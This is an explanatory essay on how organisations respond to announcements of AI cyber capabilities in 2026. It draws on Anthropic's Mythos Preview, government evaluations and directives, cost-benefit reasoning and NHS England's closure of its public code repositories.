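# How institutions overreact to or neglect announcements of new AI capabilities

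## From an AI company's claim to an organisation's order

A capability announcement is a public statement by an AI company, an evaluator or a government that an AI system can do something important that it could not do before. In 2026 several such announcements concerned computer security, because AI models had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. Hospitals, banks, ministries and regulators mostly play no part in building these models, but each has to decide whether the news calls for an operational response, meaning a change in what the organisation does rather than what its leaders say. Some overreact by taking measures whose burden outweighs the protection they could reasonably bring, while others neglect the news and leave undone repairs that were available and worth making.

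The same news can lead similar organisations to opposite decisions. Cal.com, which makes a scheduling tool, and Discourse, which makes forum software, had both published their products' code for years. Cal.com stopped in April 2026. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued that AI can now search published code systematically for weaknesses, citing a 27-year-old flaw that an AI had found in BSD, a family of operating systems known for security. Discourse (2026) replied the same month. It took the threat seriously and mentioned Anthropic's new Mythos model by name, but kept its code public. It argued that attackers can probe a running web service without seeing the code, while outside defenders need to read the code to help fix it. It also suspected that security was a convenient cover for commercial motives at Cal.com, such as keeping competitors from copying the product.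 Outsiders cannot verify this, but any drastic step that follows a frightening announcement may have other motives.

In May the same disagreement arose within the British state. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, withdrew much of its public code, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) then advised departments to keep their code open.

Managers seldom test a model themselves. A company tests it and announces the findings, outside evaluators check them, journalists report them, and expert agencies (public bodies with the technical authority to advise others) make recommendations. Managers then decide what to do, and staff carry out the decision. People at each stage make a different kind of statement, and mistaking one kind for another causes a good deal of trouble.

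### Software and encryption in brief

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into a working program. Many organisations keep theirs online in a public repository, often on GitHub, where anyone may read and copy it. A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, and an exploit is a working way of using that mistake. A patch corrects the mistake, but it only works once the people who run the program install it. Remediation is the whole job of finding a vulnerability, fixing it and getting the fix installed.

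Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If programmers make a mistake in the code that does the scrambling, an ordinary patch fixes it. If mathematicians find a weakness in the method itself, every product that uses the method has to switch to another one, which can take years. One such switch is already under way, to post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

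### What Anthropic tested and what it announced

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced both a model called Claude Mythos Preview and its decision not to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) includes test results that outsiders could examine because the flaws already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, apparently the one Pumfleet had in mind, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could not check that total because the company was withholding details of flaws that had not yet been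 fixed.

Anthropic then estimated the danger. It wrote that comparable abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. No test can produce this estimate, because it rests on judgements about who will get such models, how soon, and how well the targets will have defended themselves by then. The judgements may be good, but a manager who mistakes the estimate for a measurement gives it the same authority as the OpenBSD result.

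Anthropic limited access to the model because of this estimate. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their own weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic would not release models this capable more widely until it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the limits: Anthropic's staff worried most that the model could turn the vulnerabilities it found into complete working attacks.

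Holding a product back also advertises it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move, complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, gives figures that help in judging the dispute. By then the model had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. That is a good record for an automated tool, but more than a third of the reviewed findings did not merit the rating, which is a reason to discount the raw count by the same proportion.

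Schneier had reason to complain that the public had to take Anthropic's word, because the company decided what to publish. The flat denial of the company's claim looks weaker, because Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to attribute a tenfold gap to differences in the browser alone.

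### What the outside check measured

The British government set up the AI Security Institute, a research body, in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. On 13 April, the institute published its results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of exercise it used was capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

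Such tasks test one skill at a time, so the Institute had also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The staff estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

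The AI Security Institute acknowledged the exercise's limits. Its staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, it lacked security tools that real companies often run, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not yet say for certain how it would perform against well-defended ones. The model also made only ten attempts, so its three successes give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate.

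The model being tested also changed. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that Glasswing participants had received the later version, and that some people who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 were correctly describing the early one. The April evaluation's results were therefore sound, but they were for a weaker model than the one in use.

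Newer models soon overtook both versions. In June, *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*, a WaterISAC bulletin for water utilities, described the newly released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as more capable. By October, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to vetted security professionals.

### How journalists and officials retold the result

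Journalists reported the April evaluation in three different ways. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented a test result as a warning. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said that the model cannot reliably attack hardened networks, although the evaluation had left that question open. Quinn, on the news site Digit, stayed closer to the source and wrote that the matter was still unsettled. A manager's view of the danger in mid-April could depend on which of the three articles a colleague forwarded.

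Officials also changed the wording. On 15 April, two ministers wrote to business leaders that the model was "substantially more capable" at attack than any the Institute had assessed (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Six days later, a director of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and called the model "incrementally more capable" (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). Neither document mentioned the undefended network or the doubt about well-defended systems.

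The ministers added that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. In its own analysis, published in May, the AI Security Institute measured something much narrower, the length of the security tasks in one test suite that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February it had estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The two newest models had beaten that trend, but the suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to determine the new pace.

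The ministers asked for much less drastic action than their description of the threat suggested. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the defences against AI-driven attacks are the ones already recommended against ordinary attacks, starting with a board-level discussion and certification under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme. A director who read only the opening paragraphs might well have expected to do something more drastic.

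### Who can advise and who can compel

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, says it issues guidance and helps organisations recover from attacks. Under the UK's network security regulations, it gives technical support to separate "competent authorities", which take enforcement action, according to the data-protection regulator ICO. Black told operators of essential services that Ofcom expected them to follow relevant NCSC advice, and reminded them of their security duties. This gave the NCSC's recommendations a regulator's backing for those operators, though not for most other businesses.

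Advice often comes with an estimate of the danger. *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports an interview in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations to act with ten times the urgency. Horne also said that AI was not currently a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities but had not found new kinds of attack. Both statements can be true, but managers who hear only one will plan differently depending on which they hear.

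The AI Security Institute measures AI capabilities and leaves most of the advice for businesses to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Government Digital Service (GDS) sets digital standards for government departments. Its guidance of 14 May, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, recommends that departments keep code open by default. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for the open-source industry foundation OpenSSF, describes enforcement of GDS standards as inconsistent.

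Two American agencies can issue binding orders, each within a limited jurisdiction. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding operational directives, which the CIO Council's *DHS Binding Operational Directive (BOD)* defines as compulsory directions to executive-branch departments and agencies. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous ones. CISA had found that only 1 per cent of agencies' vulnerabilities fell into that class and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, cited advances in AI as one reason for the order, but said, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian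 executive branch." CISA only encouraged state governments and power companies to follow the directive. SecurityWeek noted that CISA's earlier directive was compulsory but did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, has comparable power over national security systems. The NSA describes these as government networks that contain classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, of June 2026, sets out the role of the agency's director as National Manager for those systems. The role includes issuing emergency directives and setting technical standards, according to New Kerala's *Trump Memo Expands NSA Role in Defending US Government Cyber Networks* (2026). Civilian hospitals and high-street banks are not required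 to act on NSA warnings.

Confusing advice with orders does harm in either direction. Advisers write for thousands of organisations and rely on each to make exceptions, say for a hospital scanner that runs only on old software. A manager who treats the advice as an order gives up the freedom to make those exceptions. A federal agency that treats a directive as background reading leaves open the weaknesses its staff had a duty to close.

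### From decision to execution

An order inside an organisation is usually shorter than anything that came before it. It sets out who must do what and by when, but tends to omit the reasons and the conditions attached to them. Staff told only to close every repository cannot know which ones could safely stay open, or when the instruction is no longer needed. GDS tried to prevent this in UK government guidance by asking any team that wants to close code to write down who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would follow, and to seek approval again periodically.

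Execution also takes people, and in the spring of 2026 they were in short supply. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the NCSC told organisations on 1 May to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Three weeks later Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches, but several maintainers, often volunteers, had told the company that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Discourse was better placed because its staff own the code and can push a patch to every forum the company hosts within hours. Their latest monthly release had fixed 50 security issues that an AI model had helped to find. Leaving code public is much less risky for a company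 that can patch this quickly than for one that takes months to install an update.

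## What makes a response too strong, too weak or proportionate

A response is proportionate, or calibrated, when its expected benefit, on the information available at the time, justifies its burdens, which include spending, staff time, interrupted services and losses to outsiders. An organisation overreacts when it accepts too great a burden for the protection it gets, and neglects an announcement when it passes up a measure that would have been justified.

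These judgements are useful for single measures, not for a whole organisation, because one organisation can overreact in one measure and be neglectful in another. A hospital might hear about Mythos Preview and take all its code offline, while its appointments server goes on running software with a flaw that the supplier patched months ago. The closure may be an overreaction, and leaving the server unpatched is plainly neglect. The closure can even cause the neglect, if the engineers who should be patching spend a fortnight hiding repositories.

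The political scientist Maor, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, defines over- and underreaction in much the same way, but adds that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate policy on purpose, and that it sometimes works. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks followed the old doctrine of lending freely in a panic. The US Congress set aside $700 billion for the banks and cut the sum to $475 billion once the danger had passed. Under the definition above, such a policy may not be an overreaction, because if the size of the promise calms lenders, that calm counts as one of the policy's benefits. This defence is much harder to make in computer security, because a hospital's show of resolve does not deter an attacker who is scanning for unpatched servers.

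### Beliefs, advice, activity and results

Accurate beliefs about a new capability make good measures more likely, but anyone judging a response has to look at the measure itself. A manager who wrongly thinks Mythos Preview can break into any network may respond by installing overdue updates, which was worth doing anyway. Another may have read the AI Security Institute's evaluation closely and still spend the year's budget on something that doesn't protect the servers most at risk.

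An organisation that departs from expert advice is not necessarily wrong either, because it may know something about its own systems that the adviser did not. NHS England's withdrawal of its public code conflicts with the guidance that GDS then issued. The conflict needs explaining, but it does not settle who was right. A decision can also be unsound even when everyone else makes the same one. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, an American appeals court ruling about a sunken barge, Hand (1947) reviewed a century of cases on boats that their crews had left unattended. In one, from 1843, a judge held a schooner liable after it broke loose in a gale and ran down another ship, even though crews in that harbour customarily left their boats empty.

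Two more of those cases show why a bad result does not prove a bad decision. In The Sadie, a barge was left without its attendant despite storm warnings, and the court called this negligence. In The Trenton, the attendant had gone ashore for the night when a storm arose, and the court excused the absence because no danger had been apparent beforehand. Both cases ended in damage, but they differed in what the people responsible could have known when they left.

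Institutions can see activity more easily than safety, so they may mistake one for the other. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) reports that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. The checks may have caught faults that justified the extra danger; the paper gives no figures either way. But anyone who measured safety by counting inspections would have recorded an improvement whether or not the reactors had become safer. A hospital that reports to its board how many repositories it has closed could make the same mistake. The board would learn more from the number of days that known flaws stay unpatched.

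### The missing benchmark

Kasperson and colleagues set out to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while serious ones such as smoking or radon gas in houses attract little. They called this the social amplification of risk, a process in which people and institutions strengthen or weaken a warning, and the response to it, as they pass it on. The sociologist Arie Rip objected in the same year that nobody can call a risk amplified without saying what the unamplified level would be. James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* repeats the objection with newer examples. A researcher can count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter, but the count does not show how many would be too many.

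Kasperson and colleagues, who proposed the framework, had partly conceded the point in advance. They wrote that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts, because people's responses help determine how large the risk is. This is hard to reconcile with their choice of puzzles, which they made by comparing public alarm with expert assessments. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) still find that the approach assumes somebody knows the right level of concern.

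Fieldwork strengthens the objection. In *Managing the social amplification of risk*, Busby and Onggo (2012) drew on interviews and focus groups about outbreaks of animal disease with farmers, vets, mothers of young children, officials, virologists and others. The groups tended to treat their own view as the standard and to find reasons why everyone else was exaggerating or playing down the danger. Some participants thought journalists had sensationalised bird flu, while virologists in particular thought journalists had understated it out of ignorance. Busby and Onggo conclude that often one can say only that each group believes the others are amplifying or attenuating the risk. Similarly, according to Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, a team studying the American opioid crisis found the framework helpful for organising the history but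 could not use it to judge whether society had responded appropriately.

Rip's objection holds against the claim that the public is too worried, but it is much weaker against a judgement about a particular measure. An assessor can ask what the organisation knew at the time, what options it had and what drawbacks each carried, and then whether any estimate of the danger that was reasonable at that time would have justified the choice. Sometimes none would, and the assessor can then call the measure an overreaction without knowing the true risk. If some reasonable estimates would have justified the choice and others would not, the case remains open.

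Judging whether a response is proportionate still involves values. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, which makes overreaction partly a matter of interpretation. Reassuring patients, for example, has some value, but a hospital that pays for reassurance should record that spending as reassurance so that nobody later mistakes it for security.

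### A rule for comparing measures

In the barge case, the attendant had been away for 21 hours when the vessel broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if the burden of taking precautions is smaller than the probability of the boat breaking away multiplied by the loss that would result. The burden counts even when the danger is real. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant may go ashore at times.

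Few precautions remove a danger completely. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article, therefore states the test in terms of the harm that the particular measure could have avoided. With that refinement, a measure is worth taking if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of serious harm in a year, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes and C is what the measure costs per year. The European Union's cybersecurity agency teaches the same sum in ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012). Its example is a company that suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each. Antivirus software that blocks 80 per cent of them saves €60,000 and costs €25,000, so the company should buy it.

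This example applies the rule, with invented figures, to a hospital choosing between closing its code and patching faster. The chance of a serious breach is 5 per cent a year and the loss would be £20 million, so the expected loss is £1 million a year.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Chance of a breach at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the code | 4% | £40,000 | £150,000 | 18.75% |
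| Faster patching | 40% | £400,000 | £250,000 | about 3.1% |

At this level of danger, faster patching is worthwhile but closing the code is not, because closure would break even only if it removed 15 per cent of the risk, nearly four times the assumed share. The last column gives a practical answer to Rip. Two directors may never agree on whether the chance of a breach is 4 per cent or 15 per cent, but on either estimate the hospital should patch faster and keep its code open.

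A measure saves less when others are already in place, because it reduces only the loss that remains. If faster patching has already cut the expected loss to £600,000, closing the code as well removes 4 per cent of that, or £24,000. A manager who assesses each measure as though it were the only one will overestimate the savings and adopt too many.

A capability announcement mostly bears on p. It may be good evidence that attacks will become more frequent, but whether closing code would stop them is a question about r, which is largely what Cal.com and Discourse disagreed about. Even an alarming evaluation of how well a model attacks test networks cannot settle whether closing code would help.

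The rule is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. ENISA reprints an example by Schneier about a chlorine plant that wants to guard against a terrorist attack. The loss might be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, and the yearly odds anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. Depending on its guesses, the plant can justify spending anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year. ENISA warns that people can manipulate the calculation to support a decision they have already made, and it recommends using an organisation's own record of incidents over a vendor's figures. No such record exists for rare disasters, so a board should be suspicious of a paper that gives a single total instead of a range with a break-even point, which is harder to manipulate.

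In 2002, the economists Gordon and Loeb showed that, under two standard models of how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best security budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. ENISA notes that researchers in a later study doubted whether any fixed percentage holds in general, so the figure is better used to prompt questions about a budget than to limit it.

Adding everyone's gains and losses together also raises a moral problem. Closing code may slightly burden hundreds of outside developers, while a breach may ruin the life of one patient whose records leak. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, beginning with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. This would give the patient more weight than the sum does, but it would not justify a measure that barely reduces the patient's risk.

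### When the danger is temporary

Hand observed that the danger from a moored barge is greater "if a storm threatens". Suppose that an AI company announces a model that is good at finding flaws in the hospital's kind of software, and that the risk is five times higher for the two weeks that staff need to fix the flaws they know about. During those weeks, the expected loss is equivalent to £5 million a year. Closing the code for the fortnight saves about £7,700 and costs about £5,800. The short closure is therefore worthwhile even though an indefinite one is not, so an official cannot use the case for a short closure to justify an indefinite one.

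Closure is worthwhile only by a thin margin, though. If hiding and restoring the repositories takes more than £1,900 of staff time, perhaps a few days of one engineer's work, the hospital should leave the code public. The case for closure also weakens as repairs proceed. Once repairs have removed 40 per cent of the risk, another fortnight of closure would cost more than the roughly £4,600 it would save, even if the danger were still five times its usual level.

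When a measure has a one-off cost, whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how long it will last. Faster patching gains the imaginary hospital £150,000 a year. If it first required £300,000 of new equipment, the equipment would take two years to pay for itself, so a hospital that planned to replace the whole system within a year should not buy it.

Some losses outlast the measure that caused them. Volunteers who used to read the hospital's code and report flaws may not come back when it reopens, so the hospital should count their help as lost from the day of closure. Closure also protects less when the code has been public for years, because nobody can recall the copies that others have made. A step that cannot be undone should meet a stricter standard than the simple rule sets, since waiting may bring better information. It often did in 2026, when, for example, the AI Security Institute's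 results for Mythos Preview changed within about a month. But stolen medical records cannot be recalled either, so the risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to act early. Some economists weigh these risks with "real options" methods, which put a value on the freedom to decide later.

How closely spending should follow the news may depend on how accurate the existing plan is. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, simulated an organisation that faces attacks in bursts, where each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Raising spending during bursts brought a net benefit 2.6 to 15 per cent higher than keeping it at the best constant level, with the smallest gains for organisations that were already well protected. For an organisation that started with no added protection, they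 also compared reacting to each burst with following a plan fixed in advance. Reacting improved the result by only 0.04 to 0.6 per cent when the plan was based on the correct average of about 61 attacks a year, but by 7.6 to 11.4 per cent when it was based on 27.

In that simulation, getting the average danger right mattered far more than reacting to each scare. But Callegaro and colleagues assumed that a breach does no more damage during a burst than at other times, which they admit may be false. They also modelled protection that builds up and wears out gradually, so their results are little help in judging a measure that a manager can switch on and off in an afternoon.

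### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that computers would read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the affected code. According to Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, surprisingly little went wrong. That result could mean either that the repairs worked or that the alarm was false.

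Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending on Y2K at about £20 billion over three years, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts the worldwide total at nearly £400 billion. Sceptics pointed to countries that had apparently done little and come through just as well, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The CFO argued that many of those countries depended less on computers and so had less at stake. The £1.6 million quoted for Italy covered only the running costs of co-ordination, according to Computer Weekly. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software patches went out worldwide, so those who had not prepared benefited from the work of those who had.

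The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) makes a better argument, because it relies on what people could have known beforehand. Quiggin grants that the Y2K work prevented some relatively minor problems and brought some side benefits, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on compliance was wasted. Quiggin also argues that the evidence available early in 1999 already supported a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", or repairing each fault when it appears. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 30 per cent of failures to occur before 2000, since many programs work with future dates, yet Quiggin adds that 1999 passed without a serious incident, even among organisations that had done little to prepare.

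If Gartner's share was right, the failures still to come were little more than twice as numerous as those that had already passed almost unnoticed. That was real evidence, and organisations that ignored it in late 1999 deserve some criticism, but it was not conclusive. Failures spread over a year are easier to repair than failures that all happen on one night and need the same engineers. Repairing systems only after they fail also suits payroll, where staff can correct a mistake the next day, much better than equipment that keeps a patient alive.

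The definitions have to be applied to each measure separately, because the £20 billion paid for thousands of measures at different dates. Within the same programme, inspecting critical systems in 1997 could be proportionate and testing trivial ones in late 1999 could be an overreaction. A step could also be defensible even if the forecast behind it was wrong. Quiggin recalls that governments withdrew non-essential embassy staff from countries they expected to suffer badly. The forecast was wrong, but bringing people home for a few weeks is fairly cheap and easy to reverse. For the same reason, a quiet year after an AI company's warning will not show whether the precautions were worth taking.

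### The case for precaution and against it

The precautionary principle holds that when harm could be grave or irreversible, people should act without waiting for proof that it will happen. The strongest argument for it starts with the chlorine plant example. Nobody has a reliable p to put into the rule for the rarest and worst events, and an organisation that waits for one may suffer the disaster first. Multiplying probability by loss also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a steady run of minor losses with the same average. Kasperson and colleagues point out that most people do not see risk that way. Most people's view is reasonable, because a single catastrophe can destroy an organisation before its losses average out.

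British flood policy shows how a response can be too weak when a government is unwilling to spend money on the worst case. Maor describes a "no-regret" approach to adapting to climate change, under which the government aimed to make the country more resilient to a range of possible futures. It did not tailor its flood measures to the extremes, and they failed when the predicted winter floods came. Requiring every measure to be worth its cost in every possible future rules out most protection against the bad ones.

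The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry dangers of their own, so the principle can forbid both acting and not acting. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. Bearth and Siegrist report that Chancellor Angela Merkel would no longer accept the small remaining risk of nuclear power. Critics replied that keeping the reactors would have let Germany burn less coal and emit less carbon dioxide. The principle can apply to coal as well as to reactors, and it gives no basis for choosing between them. Closing source code raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since it keeps out helpful readers as well as attackers.

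An organisation therefore has to make some comparison of costs and benefits, even if the numbers are rough. The principle is most useful for correcting that comparison. It gives the organisation reason to give up more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not survive, and to prefer reversible measures while the danger is still unclear. A two-week closure can fit that description if somebody has the authority to end it and a date on which to decide.

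## NHS England's withdrawal of public code in 2026

NHS England's order of 29 April 2026, an internal guidance note called SDLC-8, set a date for closing its public code but none for reopening it. Several people leaked the story to Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, which was once the health service's digital unit. Eden published the note's text in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), on the blog shkspr.mobi.

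### The rules before the order

Until then, official policy had favoured publication. NHSX had set out the government's service standard, under which developers write code in the open from the start and leave out only sensitive items such as secret keys. The health service's own version allowed teams to keep code closed if they had a good reason. Eden quotes government advice that such cases are very few, mainly code for unannounced policies and code that guards against fraud. SDLC-8 replaced this case-by-case approach by making closed the default for all repositories.

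Four months earlier, NHS England had said that it followed these standards, after its open-source policy pages disappeared from its websites. Digital Health News reported the removal in *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025). A spokesperson called it a routine clean-up of policies that had lapsed when NHSX merged into other bodies in 2021, and said the government's service standards were the policy in force.

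### The warning and the order

The order probably followed a warning from outside NHS England. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that looks for threats to open-source technology, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and found vulnerabilities in open-source software that the NHS used. Its executive director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told NHS England about them. The trade journal HSJ called the vulnerabilities "pretty severe" and understood that the warning had led to SDLC-8 (*NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears*, 2026).

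Harbuz said that the flaws were not unique to the NHS, but that attackers who exploited them could seriously affect services used by the public. He also told the journal that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". If HSJ is right that his warning led to the withdrawal, he disagreed with NHS England's response to it.

The order came 22 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It made every repository private by default, though staff could still see code if they had a legitimate need. Any team that wanted a public repository had to show "an explicit and exceptional need" and get formal approval from the Engineering Board. NHS England reasoned that public repositories reveal a system's design and configuration as well as its code, and that models such as Mythos can now process and reason about this material in bulk. Teams had a week, including a bank holiday, to request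 an exemption by the end of 6 May. The switch to private was set for 11 May.

That last date may not have applied to everyone. The order set it for "P&P" public repositories without explaining the abbreviation. If P&P was one part of NHS England, that would help explain why a lot of code was still public weeks later.

NHS England described the measure more mildly in public. A spokesperson told Digital Health News, in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, that it was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" while it assessed the impact of new AI models, and that it would keep publishing code where there was "a clear need". The order to staff, however, covered all repositories and required the need to be exceptional. Neither the order nor the statement set a date for finishing the assessment or specified what finding would lead NHS England to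 publish again.

### Objections and the advice of 14 May

Opponents published an open letter on 1 May asking NHS England to keep its code open. The letter had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on the order and more than 2,000 by mid-May, according to Eden. On 4 May the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study and share, objected in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026). The FSFE made much the same case for open code as Discourse had in April, adding that closing the code would not remove existing copies. It asked NHS England to drop the blanket policy and publish SDLC-8.

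A separate petition on Parliament's website, Beedell's *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*, attracted far less support. It had 101 signatures in late June, and the government replies only to petitions that reach 10,000.

Saif Abed, a founding partner of the cybersecurity advisers AbedGraham Group, defended the order, telling Digital Health News that closure was "a sensible temporary step" as the threat changed. He expected NHS England to then publish an assessment of the danger from models like Mythos and fund a plan to deal with it. In September, Sal Kimmich and Simon John reported in a guest article for OpenSSF that NHS England had still not published a threat model.

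GDS and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the UK government guidance on open code and AI on 14 May, three days after the planned switch. The guidance had not yet been published when NHS England departed from the general policy of open code in April. However, NHS England did not change its decision after the guidance addressed the question it was facing.

GDS cited recent public reports of organisations restricting access to their code, without naming NHS England. It took these reports as a sign of how quickly leaders may choose blanket closure when they are uncertain. Eden, in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), called the guidance "brutal" and summed up this passage as telling non-technical managers to stop overreacting. Kimmich and John called it a direct rebuttal. These commentators are probably right that GDS had NHS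 England in mind, since it was writing within days of the news about the NHS, but most of the harshness is in their descriptions rather than in the guidance.

### What GDS told departments to do

GDS gave four recommendations: meet a minimum standard of security, keep code open by default, justify and review each exception, and make repairs faster. Under the minimum standard, each public repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a monitored address where outsiders can report vulnerabilities. The team must keep passwords, internal network addresses and similar details out of the repository, and use tools that automatically check for such secrets and for known flaws. It must be able to show that it designed the system securely and that it meets agreed deadlines for patching serious flaws. If nobody maintains a repository, the team should mark it as archived, and any service still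 running on that code must get an owner or be shut down.

According to GDS, the standard was not a new burden because UK government policy already assumed all this. GDS also said that departments could not close their code instead of meeting the standard. A department that cannot maintain a system safely should find the staff to do so, perhaps by sharing them with other departments, or retire the system. Its owners may close the code only if the system meets the standard and publication would open a specific and credible route to harm.

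NHS England teams had to persuade a board that their code should be public, whereas under the GDS guidance a team has to explain why its code should be private, and the permission expires unless somebody renews it. This matters a lot in practice when staff are busy, because most teams will accept the default.

The guidance doesn't cover one situation, though, and it may have been NHS England's. Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in a team's code, and the repair will take a month. Until then the system doesn't meet the minimum standard, so on a strict reading the team cannot use the exception. GDS's other remedies are to hire people or to retire the system, and neither helps within days, especially if patients depend on the service. Closing that one repository until the repair is ready could well be proportionate. NHS England would have had less to object to if GDS had allowed for this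 case.

### How much code disappeared

Outsiders have published conflicting counts. Eden put the number of closed repositories at nearly 200 in mid-May. OpenSSF's guest authors wrote that reports as of 17 May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. They named no source for the higher figure and described the closure as only partial. At the end of May, an independent tracker's page on *NHS England* listed 1,287 repositories, 371 of them classed as active, across nine GitHub organisations (accounts that group related projects).

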